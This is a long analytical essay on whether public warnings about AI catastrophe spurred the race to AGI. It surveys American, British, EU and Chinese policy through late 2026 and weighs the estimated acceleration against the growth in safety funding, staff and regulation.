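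Some researchers think the race is largely an American invention. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that US-associated actors constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. He also co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, so the two sources are not independent support for this view.

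Warnings explain only why some officials thought the race had a finish line. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) distinguishes the usual American view, that the country should keep a general lead in technology, from the view that it should race to superintelligence. If AI resembles electricity, a country that comes second loses some money and influence, but if it resembles the atomic bomb in 1945, coming second could be a disaster. A competitive official can hold the first view without any warning, but to hold the second he has to believe that AI could quickly become overwhelmingly powerful. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and their readers had been making that argument for years before ChatGPT.

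The two views also lead to different policies on chips. Someone who believes the race has a finish line should refuse to sell China the chips to reach it, while someone who defines winning as Sacks does, as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", should sell as many as possible. Biden's officials restricted chip exports, and the Trump administration loosened the controls. Policy therefore moved away from the view that the warnings had encouraged, even though officials talked about the race as much as before.

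### Bessent's reply and the proposed ban

On Sunday 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which also gave a warning, followed on Tuesday 8 September. That same day, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the administration's view on a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He said that "nothing else matters" if China pulled ahead on AI.

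Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, which reported these remarks, adds that the administration saw slowing down as a threat in itself. President Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei called for one that weekend.

Bessent reasoned much as Altman had in his 2015 email to Musk, with China in place of Google. Neither had to deny the danger, because both assumed that a rival would go ahead whatever they did. People who warn about AI may therefore convince an official that it is dangerous and still fail to slow its development, unless they also convince him that the rival would stop.

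Bessent's remark can't be attributed to the warnings. He was defending a position the administration had held since January 2025. He also had recent reasons to think AI important, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra the previous Thursday and announced its proof of a famous mathematical problem on the day he spoke.

Other politicians heard the same warnings and wanted to ban the technology. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that September. According to an article in *Reason*, their bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar called for the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The September bill had not become law by early December.

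The bill is much closer to what the people giving warnings had asked for than any of the documents about racing. In October 2025, more than 1,000 of them had called for a ban on superintelligence. The two politicians behind the bill have little power over the administration, so it is weak evidence about what the government will do. But it shows that some politicians in Washington respond to warnings with something other than racing.

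### Whether warnings created the wish to race

The United States would almost certainly have competed with China over AI even if nobody had warned of catastrophe. Its defence officials wanted more AI in 2019, its companies wanted contracts and lighter regulation, and its politicians had found that citing China helped them win support for almost any proposal. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," the China specialist Samm Sacks told Transformer. Foreign Policy's *Why Washington Fixates on AI* reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, called for an AI project like the Manhattan Project because "we are in a tech race with China".

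Warnings of catastrophe probably gave US national security policy some of its language, including "decisive strategic advantage" and perhaps the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. They may also have partly motivated a few officials in the Biden administration. Those officials had some influence over one important policy, the chip controls, which were designed to slow a competitor.

A senator who already wants to spend money on AI may find it easier to win support if colleagues compare AI to the atomic bomb instead of office software. If so, the effect should be visible in what the government has done, but so far it has done little of what the comparison implies. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay in May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones had come true or were on course, while the political ones had mostly failed. The laboratories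 had not merged into a national project, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used its emergency powers over industry to build such a project.

Aschenbrenner set deadlines of 2028 or later for some of these predictions, so they may still come true. Landau-Taylor's prediction that a government convinced of AI's importance would take over the research for military purposes may also still come true. By late 2026, private companies were still funding most of the race to AGI, and they had been racing each other since well before anyone proposed a Manhattan Project.

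## Britain, the EU and China: restraint, racing or both

Other governments heard the same warnings as the US government in 2023, and some responded by funding safety research or writing rules for the most powerful models. The warnings reached every government at about the same time, so they alone can't explain the different responses.

### British money before and after the warnings

Rishi Sunak's government promised money for AI before it began to talk about extinction. In the Budget of 15 March 2023, a week before the date on the pause letter, the chancellor announced around £900 million for computing power, according to the UK government's *Government commits up to £3.5 billion to future of tech and science*. The money was for an "exascale" supercomputer several times more powerful than any in Britain and for the AI Research Resource, a set of machines for AI researchers. The Treasury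 pointed to products rather than dangers, citing ChatGPT and the announcement of Google's Bard, according to SCL's *Tech aspects of 2023 Budget* (2023). A review that month had also found that British researchers urgently needed more computing power to stay competitive.

In April the UK government added £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large, general-purpose AI systems such as those behind ChatGPT. In *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers said the taskforce would build "sovereign" national capabilities, pay for infrastructure and trials in public services, and make Britain globally competitive. They also promised safety, largely so that people would trust AI enough to use it. The funding came a month after the pause letter, but ministers had first announced the taskforce in March.

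On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) cites two people who knew about the meeting as saying that Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have heard about the statement while the centre was still collecting signatures, or the sources may have misremembered.

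In an interview in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled the three men telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating, and said that "the pace of development was surprising even to them". He heard about AI's power and its danger from the same people on the same afternoon, so we can't tell from the meeting whether the power or the danger impressed him more.

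Within weeks, the government was describing its taskforce differently. On 12 June, Sunak (2023, *PM London Tech Week speech*) told technology executives that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" and counted the whole £100 million as spending on AI safety. Six days later, the government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that safety research would be a key focus for the coming months. Hogarth, the taskforce's new leader, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after he took the job.

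The British government set aside £100 million to compete in AI, then redirected much of it to a different purpose after hearing the warnings. This is nearly the opposite of what the claim that warnings make governments race would predict. Some of the change was surely relabelling, but the taskforce later hired researchers and tested models for dangerous abilities.

### The Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute

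Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October, a week before he hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He told people not to lose sleep over the risk and said Britain would not "rush to regulate". But he thought leaders had a responsibility to act because so many of AI's biggest developers were giving the warning themselves, so he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

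In the same speech he promoted the supercomputer, offered £100 million for AI in medicine, and argued that leading the world in safe AI would bring Britain jobs and investment, so he evidently saw no conflict between safety and economic growth.

At the Bletchley summit, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the last day, the UK's taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it would look for every kind of risk, from bias to "humanity losing control of AI completely". The institute also got priority access to the AI Research Resource, by then a £300 million network, so some of the spending on computing also supported safety research.

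The rest of the £900 million probably did little to speed up AGI. The exascale machine was also meant for climate science and drug discovery. The Labour government that took office in 2024 shelved it, then revived it a year later. The sum was small compared with Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI.

The institute gained expertise but little power over companies. British negotiators asked the laboratories for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network. The companies refused, and officials later admitted privately that asking had been a mistake, according to TIME. By May 2026 the institute had roughly 100 employees and £360 million in public funding, and had found serious safety gaps in every leading model it tested. The Star contrasts that funding with the roughly $10 million the American equivalent would receive that year. The British figure seems to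 cover several years, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but still very large.

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech.

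Ministers still feared losing control of AI after they dropped the word "safety". Ten days later, in a statement recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), the government cited a report led by Yoshua Bengio and said risks might come "from the models themselves". Kyle also insisted that the institute's work would not change.

The government's case for the institute did shift towards growth. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, UK ministers said a revitalised institute would raise public confidence in AI and "drive its uptake across the economy". At the same time, they announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. If testing reassures customers, money for safety may bring some additional money into AI, though the reassurance would be the cause rather than the warnings.

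By April 2026 ministers were also talking about a race. Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, said Britain had to build up its AI sector or risk losing the "race for the future" (Caithness Business, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, 2026). Some people wanted both restraint and investment. Fortune's (2026) article about the campaign group ControlAI quotes someone who said success would mean "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities" and official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat.

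### Burnham's call for human control

After Jacob Coxon's post in September 2026, a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models, as Lichtenberg reports. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further than his predecessors on 30 November. He told MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and that nations must agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20 countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" under Britain's presidency in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). It would have four parts:

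- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier, but he also had a warning from his own officials. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter dated 29 November in which the institute's leaders told him there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The warnings of 2023 had therefore helped create a body that was warning the government three years later. A study of only the weeks after a famous letter could easily miss this kind of effect.

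Burnham had other reasons to act. A cyberattack had recently hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and he suspected the attackers had used AI. His Budget put £500 million into testing advanced models, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. The announcement doesn't give separate figures for each purpose, so the share for preventing a catastrophe is unknown. The bill he promised to pass is about cyber security, and the compact is still only a proposal.

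### The EU's law and its gigafactories

The EU started with rules. The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT and the extinction statement. Early versions of the act dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. Negotiators added most of the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT had become widely known and many people had read the warnings.

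The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, used the warnings to promote a law the Commission had already proposed. In *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*, von der Leyen (2023) found it "telling" that "even the makers and inventors of AI" wanted politicians to regulate them. Three days later, on 13 September, von der Leyen (2023) read the extinction statement to the European Parliament and urged it to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. She also proposed a global panel of AI experts, modelled on the one for climate change.

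A few minutes later she offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's public supercomputers to train their models. She presented the offer as a way to benefit from machines the EU had already paid for, and earlier in the speech she had called an edge in key technologies "an economic and national security imperative" without mentioning extinction. This counts against reading the speech as an example of the awareness effect, as a critic might.

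Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite the speech as evidence that talk of catastrophe was already shaping policy. They also point to Bengio's appointment in October 2024 as chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They think such talk distracts regulators from present harms. The appointment is better evidence of influence than the speech, because the code affects what companies must do. But the Act has many rules about present harms, so in this case the EU did not choose one concern over the other.

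Much larger sums for building AI came later. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €20 billion for "gigafactories", computing centres large enough to train the most advanced models. By November 2026 she was planning seven of them for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. Her main reasons were competitiveness and technological independence. She announced the February plan 17 months after quoting the extinction statement, but only three weeks after OpenAI and its partners said they would invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. The American investment is much more likely than the statement to have prompted her plan.

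### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

China's State Council published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. Many people trace it to AlphaGo. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, argues in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that AlphaGo's victories were China's "Sputnik moment", a shock like the one Americans felt when the Soviet Union launched its satellite in 1957. He writes that more than 280 million people in China watched AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and the plan came out less than two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017.

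The second match came too late to have inspired such a large plan, although it may have helped officials promote it. The first match is more likely to have inspired it. *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that two professors who had advised the Chinese government said Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on politicians. But AlphaGo can't be the whole explanation, because AI was already part of China's "Internet Plus" industrial policy in July 2015. The Obama administration's AI research strategy of October 2016 may also have encouraged Chinese officials to write their own.

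The plan's stated reasons for developing AI are that it is a new focus of international competition and a new engine of economic growth, and that it could improve public services. The dangers it mentions concern jobs, privacy, law and social stability. It shows little sign of influence from the warnings of Bostrom, Hawking or Musk. The best-known explanation for China's plan is AlphaGo, which was a capability release, so that explanation supports the view that demonstrations rather than warnings draw governments into AI.

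Critics of the warnings could reply that DeepMind met its first big investor through people who worried about AI. By that argument, China's plan would be a distant result of one introduction in 2010, not of anything Chinese officials read about extinction.

### Warnings, chips or DeepSeek

Chinese leaders first gave AGI a prominent place in national policy on 28 April 2023, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention both to developing "general artificial intelligence" and to preventing its risks. This was five weeks after the pause letter and five months after the release of ChatGPT. Regulators had already published draft rules for services like ChatGPT on 11 April. Those rules dealt largely with political content and accuracy, so they were more likely a response to ChatGPT than to the letter, which warned about losing control of civilisation.

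Warnings may have had more influence on China's diplomacy. China signed the Bletchley Declaration. Chinese scientists such as Zeng Yi had signed the extinction statement, so officials did not have to rely on warnings from Westerners. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and that China must become self-reliant in advanced chips and software.

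American export controls are the most convincing explanation for that second demand. In May 2024 China set up a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), its largest so far. It was the third such fund, and the first dated from 2014, so the controls probably strengthened an existing policy rather than creating one. This complicates the case for using the controls to slow China down, since they also gave its government a reason to spend more.

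DeepSeek's success with R1 in January 2025 showed that a Chinese company could come close to the American leaders despite the controls. Xi met DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and other executives a few weeks later. But R1 can't have caused China's investment in a 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) national AI fund, which was established days before the model came out.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

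American officials who favour a race often assume that China is already in one. The evidence for this differs between China's companies and its government. DeepSeek says its goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in February 2025 that AGI was his company's main objective too. American laboratories declare the same goal, and Chinese firms may likewise do so partly to attract staff and investors.

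China's government has emphasized using AI more than developing AGI. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set a target of 70% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027, mostly in industry, science and public services, but no target date for AGI. Even the Politburo's phrase of April 2023 may not refer to AGI, because the Chinese term can mean either human-level AI or merely AI with many uses. This fits Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that Americans largely invented the story that China is racing to build superintelligence.

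An American official who says a pause is pointless because China won't stop is relying on a claim about Chinese intentions that the public evidence doesn't establish. China could still have a secret state project, and a government that wants AI in every factory will also pay for chips that could train an AGI.

### Trump and Xi in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI directly at the White House on 24 September 2026, 12 days after Amodei called for a slowdown. Xi urged that AI stay "under human control", while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, and the White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That would make Bostrom's word a new name for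 AI in general, so its use doesn't show that the two men discussed the danger he described.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that the US had tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. On the same trip, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

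The most specific result concerned military AI. Scott Bessent, who had said in September that America couldn't pause, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work, and Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks. It extends a November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the warnings of September 2026 can't fully explain it. Requiring human involvement in military decisions also would not slow the development of AGI.

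### What came first, what it cost and why

The table compares the three responses. The sums are pledges rather than confirmed spending, the European figure includes private money, and none of them is for AGI alone.

| | First major step | Money for safety | Money for building or using AI | Main reasons for building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Computing money, March 2023 | £100 million in 2023, £360 million for the institute by 2026 | About £900 million for computing in 2023 | Growth and competitiveness |
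| EU | Draft AI Act, April 2021 | No comparable total | €20 billion for gigafactories in 2025, about €30 billion by 2026 | Competitiveness and independence |
| China | National AI plan, July 2017 | No comparable total | 60 billion yuan AI fund in 2025, besides the chip funds | Growth, international competition and security |

None of the three cited the danger of extinction as a reason to start building AI after a famous warning. Britain and China were already building it, and the EU had already written a law. When their leaders cited catastrophe, they argued for testing, rules or international agreements. Britain's transfer of money to safety would be hard to explain if officials were using talk of growth to hide a wish to own a dangerous technology.

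A country's position in the race may explain its response better than the warnings do. Britain had little chance of beating American companies to AGI, so it gave up little by specialising in safety. China was behind in chips, and limits on the most advanced AI would restrict its American rivals first. The United States was ahead and had the most to lose from a pause. If this is right, the responses of Britain and the EU are poor evidence of how a government behaves when it thinks it could win. Xi might also stop supporting controls if China took the lead.

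## How large the effect could be, and what is set against it

Even if warnings inspired an AGI company, they backfired only if that company did more harm than the warnings did good. Estimating the net effect means weighing the acceleration warnings caused against the caution, safety work and regulation they also caused. Nobody has measured it, but a rough calculation shows which disagreements matter most.

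### An estimate for OpenAI

The expected acceleration from one company is:

Expected acceleration = P × M × S

- P is the probability that the company would not have existed without warnings.
- M is the number of months by which its work would have brought AGI forward if nobody else could have done the same work.
- S is the share of that advance that others would not have supplied.

S depends on how replaceable OpenAI was. If competitors would have done almost everything OpenAI did at almost the same time, S is close to zero. All the inputs in this table are assumptions, meant to cover most of what a reasonable person might believe about OpenAI.

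| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (assumed) | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| M (assumed) | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| S (assumed) | 5% | 25% | 75% |
| Expected acceleration | 0.06 months (about 2 days) | 1.5 months | 14.4 months |

The high result is 240 times the low one. The middle result averages two possibilities. If OpenAI would have existed without the warnings, they did not speed up AGI by this route, and if it would not have, they brought AGI forward by three months.

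The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the other two at their middle values.

| Input changed | Result at its low value | Result at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 months | 2.4 months |
| M | 0.75 months | 3 months |
| S | 0.3 months | 4.5 months |

S makes the most difference because it has the widest range. That range is an assumption, but it is wide because the evidence about what other companies would have done without OpenAI is mixed, whereas the founders' emails give at least some idea of whether OpenAI needed the warnings.

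### Whether others would have done the same work

Companies other than OpenAI were also capable of important advances. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) found that Google, OpenAI and Meta had developed a large fraction of the algorithmic innovations behind large language models. The heads of Google and Meta had heard the warnings and dismissed them, so those two companies would probably have kept working on AI whatever Bostrom wrote.

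Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (NDTV's *We were working on chatbot too*). He has also said that Google had similar technology first but held it back because it was not reliable or safe enough (Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026)). Pichai has an obvious interest in making OpenAI's lead sound small. His account also partly supports the other side, since Google declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's success and hurried to release Bard.

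GPT-3 gives another indication of how far ahead OpenAI was. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had a better model seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and Meta made an equally good one openly available after 23 months. But DeepMind and Meta had seen GPT-3 by then, so these delays don't show how long they would have taken without it. The study's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up work on larger language models at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. That would not necessarily bring AGI six months closer, because AGI may need other things that take longer.

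The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, thinks people who feared AI were much harder to replace. henryaj quotes the journalist Karen Hao's account that Dario Amodei wanted to train GPT-2's successor on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, while many of his colleagues at OpenAI doubted it would work. If his own colleagues doubted it, other companies might have waited years to try. henryaj admits that "perhaps all this would have happened anyway".

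In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture calls it dangerous to argue that speeding up AI does little harm when others would soon do the same. One problem with the argument is that five laboratories could each point to the other four and be right that they make little difference alone, although together they are responsible for the whole speedup. The same problem applies to the formula. If warnings inspired both OpenAI and Anthropic, Anthropic can't count as OpenAI's replacement, and S depends on what companies that ignored the warnings would have done.

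### Estimates of days and weeks

Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who later set up a fund for AI safety, had the most detailed public argument about these numbers in early 2023. Christiano had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training AI on people's judgements that was used in ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends that work against the charge that it sped up AI. He "wildly" guesses that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period, and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

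Habryka replied that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI as about $10 billion of investment, and that most of its success came from RLHF. He put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes this a 2–5% increase. Christiano found the percentage plausible, but calculated that an increase of that size would bring AGI forward by only a week or two. Allowing for other effects, he guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought much of the new money would go directly towards AGI, and partly because he saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race far more intense.

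These guesses already allow for replaceability, so they correspond to M × S in the formula. With a P of 50%, Habryka's figures imply that warnings caused an expected acceleration of 4 to 8 weeks, and Christiano's imply half a week to 2 weeks. The middle estimate of 1.5 months falls within Habryka's range, which covers only ChatGPT. OpenAI also produced GPT-3 and GPT-4, so someone who accepts Habryka's reasoning should probably choose a higher figure for the whole company.

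Neither man is a neutral judge. Christiano was defending his own career, and Habryka had spent two years telling people that RLHF would make AI easier to sell. They also made their guesses before GPT-4 came out and before AI companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, so neither could account for the later boom.

Christiano and Habryka disagreed most about how much history depends on chance. Christiano thinks ChatGPT drew so much attention because people had not noticed how good language models already were, and that they would have noticed by the time of GPT-4 at the latest. He wrote that he tends to believe "fundamentals matter more", while Habryka sees events as "more contingent and random". Christiano also complained that if OpenAI's existence, Google's leadership, the transformer and every other cause each got credit on Habryka's scale, the total would be many times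 the growth that actually occurred.

Another participant pointed out that such totals can legitimately exceed 100%. If neither of two founders would have started a company without the other, the whole company depended on each of them. For the same reason, adding an estimate for Anthropic to the one for OpenAI would be a mistake. Anthropic's founders made much of their contribution at OpenAI, and the sum would count it twice.

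### Whether early acceleration makes later progress smoother

Some of the months gained early may be lost by the time AGI arrives. Christiano argues that holding back a useful technique creates an "overhang", a gap between what AI could do and what people have made it do. While the gap grows, people underestimate AI and spend little on it. When they notice, they can close the gap quickly, so progress is more abrupt than it would have been.

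For the same reason, he would rather see the first AI that transforms society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. A company spending $10 billion has less room to train a far larger system next. He also thinks that most useful safety work will happen once researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, so he cares less about time lost in 2018 than about time lost at the end. He expects these effects to cancel most of the benefit of delaying RLHF. Cancelling two thirds of the middle estimate would reduce it from 1.5 months to half a month.

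Conjecture rejects this argument too, and says that a merely plausible case for making AI more capable is not enough. The overhang argument is strongest if the supply of computing power grows at the same rate whatever AI companies do. But chipmakers expand because customers order chips, and AI companies have ordered enormous numbers of them since 2023. Without those orders, there would have been less spare capacity for anyone to use later.

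The argument also depends on what holds AGI back. If it is the price of computing power, OpenAI's early models did not bring AGI much closer, and they gave safety researchers something to study sooner. If it is a shortage of ideas, learning in 2020 how well larger models work permanently shortened the time left before AGI. Both matter to some degree, so AGI will probably still arrive somewhat sooner than it would have without the early models.

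### What else the warnings produced

Funding for AI safety has grown quickly. The funders listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, gave about $550 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounted for about $400 million of the 2025 total. These figures are rough. For example, the 2026 estimate for the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy is just twice the amount it had moved by June.

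The totals also count some money twice, because funders give to each other. Adding what research groups raise would increase this double counting. For example, the research group *FAR.AI* secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, but according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), its main supporters include Coefficient Giving and two other funders on the list.

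AI developers have contributed much less through joint funds. Late in 2023, leading developers and some philanthropists set up an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Microsoft had invested a thousand times as much in OpenAI that January. These totals exclude what the companies pay their own safety researchers.

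*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of people working full-time on AI safety rose from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. Of those 1,100, about 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar work. The author guessed the size of each organisation from its website, LinkedIn and publications. One reader noticed that earlier counts had always needed upward revision and suggested that this one might be too low by 50–100%. On the other hand, the count includes 15 people at the AI Now Institute, which mostly studies present harms and owes little to warnings of extinction.

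Company safety policies like Anthropic's look less valuable than they did in 2023. They were meant to stop a company from making its models more capable if tests found them too dangerous. Someone who helped write the original proposal concludes in *Have we already lost?* that such voluntary commitments "seem unlikely to hold".

Governments have taken more lasting steps, including Britain's £360 million for its institute and the EU's rules for general-purpose models. In Johanna's experiment, reading a frightening article about AI made Americans more willing to support a six-month pause. Such support is a benefit only if it eventually changes what companies do, and the pause proposed in the 2023 letter never happened.

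### Which benefits would have come anyway

The benefits credited to warnings might have come about without them, just as the harms might have. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition to release new models has given companies a strong incentive to build better alignment tools. If so, companies would have done some of this work without any warnings, because customers don't want a model that ignores instructions. This argument is more convincing for everyday reliability than for preventing rare disasters, because a company can ignore the risk of those for years without losing customers.

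The journalist Dylan Matthews, who now works for Coefficient Giving, takes the opposite view in Matthews (2026), *The AI people have been right a lot*. In 2015 he thought effective altruists were wasting their time on AI, but he now says that people he met at the time went on to do "incredibly impactful work". In the comments, a sceptic replied that films such as *The Terminator* had already spread the idea of dangerous machines and that companies would have wanted to understand their models anyway. Another reader thought a stronger criticism was that early safety efforts had started the AI race sooner and sped it up.

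Some benefits are easier to trace to warnings than others. Yudkowsky's warnings won over Jaan Tallinn, who now pays for a fund that gave $35 million in 2025, mostly to reduce existential risk from AI. The growth in the number of people working on AI safety is harder to attribute. Technical safety research began to grow rapidly around 2020, before ChatGPT, which suggests that earlier warnings had some effect. Policy and advocacy work sped up around 2023, but ChatGPT would have worried people then even without Hinton's warnings.

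The harm and the benefits also have some of the same causes. Chris Olah, whom Matthews praises, more or less founded the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks, then co-founded Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and will spend about $250 million on AI safety in 2026, according to a forecast in the *AI safety funder bulletin*. A reader of Matthews's post calculated that Anthropic's seven founders had pledged to give away shares worth roughly $37.8 billion. Those are promises rather than donations, and much of the money may go to causes such as global health. But a critic who blames warnings for Anthropic's existence should also give the warnings some credit for whatever its founders donate.

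### Months against staff and money

One could compare acceleration with safety work by converting both into staff-years. If AGI arrives 1.5 months early, 1,100 safety workers lose about 138 staff-years of preparation. The 700 people who joined the field between 2022 and 2025 do that much work in about ten weeks. If warnings brought in only a fifth of them, those 140 people would make up the loss in about a year. Under the high estimate of 14.4 months, the loss is 1,320 staff-years, and the same 140 people would need more than nine years to make it up.

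The conversion favours the warnings in the low and middle cases, but it rests on assumptions that few people on either side would accept:

- It treats every staff-year as equally useful. If Christiano is right that the best work will happen near the end, the lost months are worth more than the same time in 2022, and the field may be much larger by then.
- It assumes that more people can make up for less time. Some research has to proceed one step after another, and a treaty takes time to negotiate however many people work on it.
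- It counts only safety workers, although a delay would also give courts, parliaments and everyone else longer to adapt.
- It assumes that safety work makes AI safer, while some of it, like RLHF, also makes AI more useful and so may speed it up.

It is also hard to compare money invested in AI with money given to safety. The listed funders gave $550 million to safety in 2025, about a thousandth of that year's $581.7 billion in corporate AI investment. If warnings had raised that investment by 0.1%, they would have brought in about as much for AI companies as the funders gave to safety. However, another $550 million would make little difference to an industry of that size, and much of it would not go to AGI, whereas the same sum would double the safety field's small budget.

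The final measure is the risk of catastrophe. Suppose each month of acceleration adds 0.1 percentage points to that risk. The middle estimate of 1.5 months then adds 0.15 points, and the warnings did more good than harm if the work and rules they led to lowered the risk by more than that. If each month adds a full point, the work and rules must have lowered the risk by more than 1.5 points. Nobody knows how to measure how much risk a month adds or how much the work and rules removed, and people who agree about everything else can differ tenfold or more on the first.

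### What each side has to assume

Someone who believes that the warnings backfired has to assume that an important company needed them, that others would not soon have done the same work, and that much of the time lost was valuable and cannot be recovered. They also have to assume that the safety money, staff and rules would have come anyway or achieve little. None of these assumptions is absurd, but all of them have to be true to a considerable degree.

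Defenders of the warnings can reject any of the assumptions about acceleration. If they accept that the acceleration was substantial, they have to show that safety work has reduced the risk by more than the acceleration increased it, which is hard to do before anyone has built AGI. People who think AGI would be safe don't need this comparison, because they see its early arrival as a gain.

Defenders and critics of the warnings are both tempted to apply replaceability only where it helps them. A defender may say that someone would have built ChatGPT without OpenAI, yet assume that nobody would have worried about it without Bostrom and Yudkowsky. A critic may say that market pressure would have produced the safety research, but doubt that it would have produced the chatbot. If Christiano is right that fundamentals mostly decide when things happen, the warnings did less harm than critics fear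 and less good than the people who gave them hope. Both effects could be large if Habryka is right that a few people and decisions can change a great deal.
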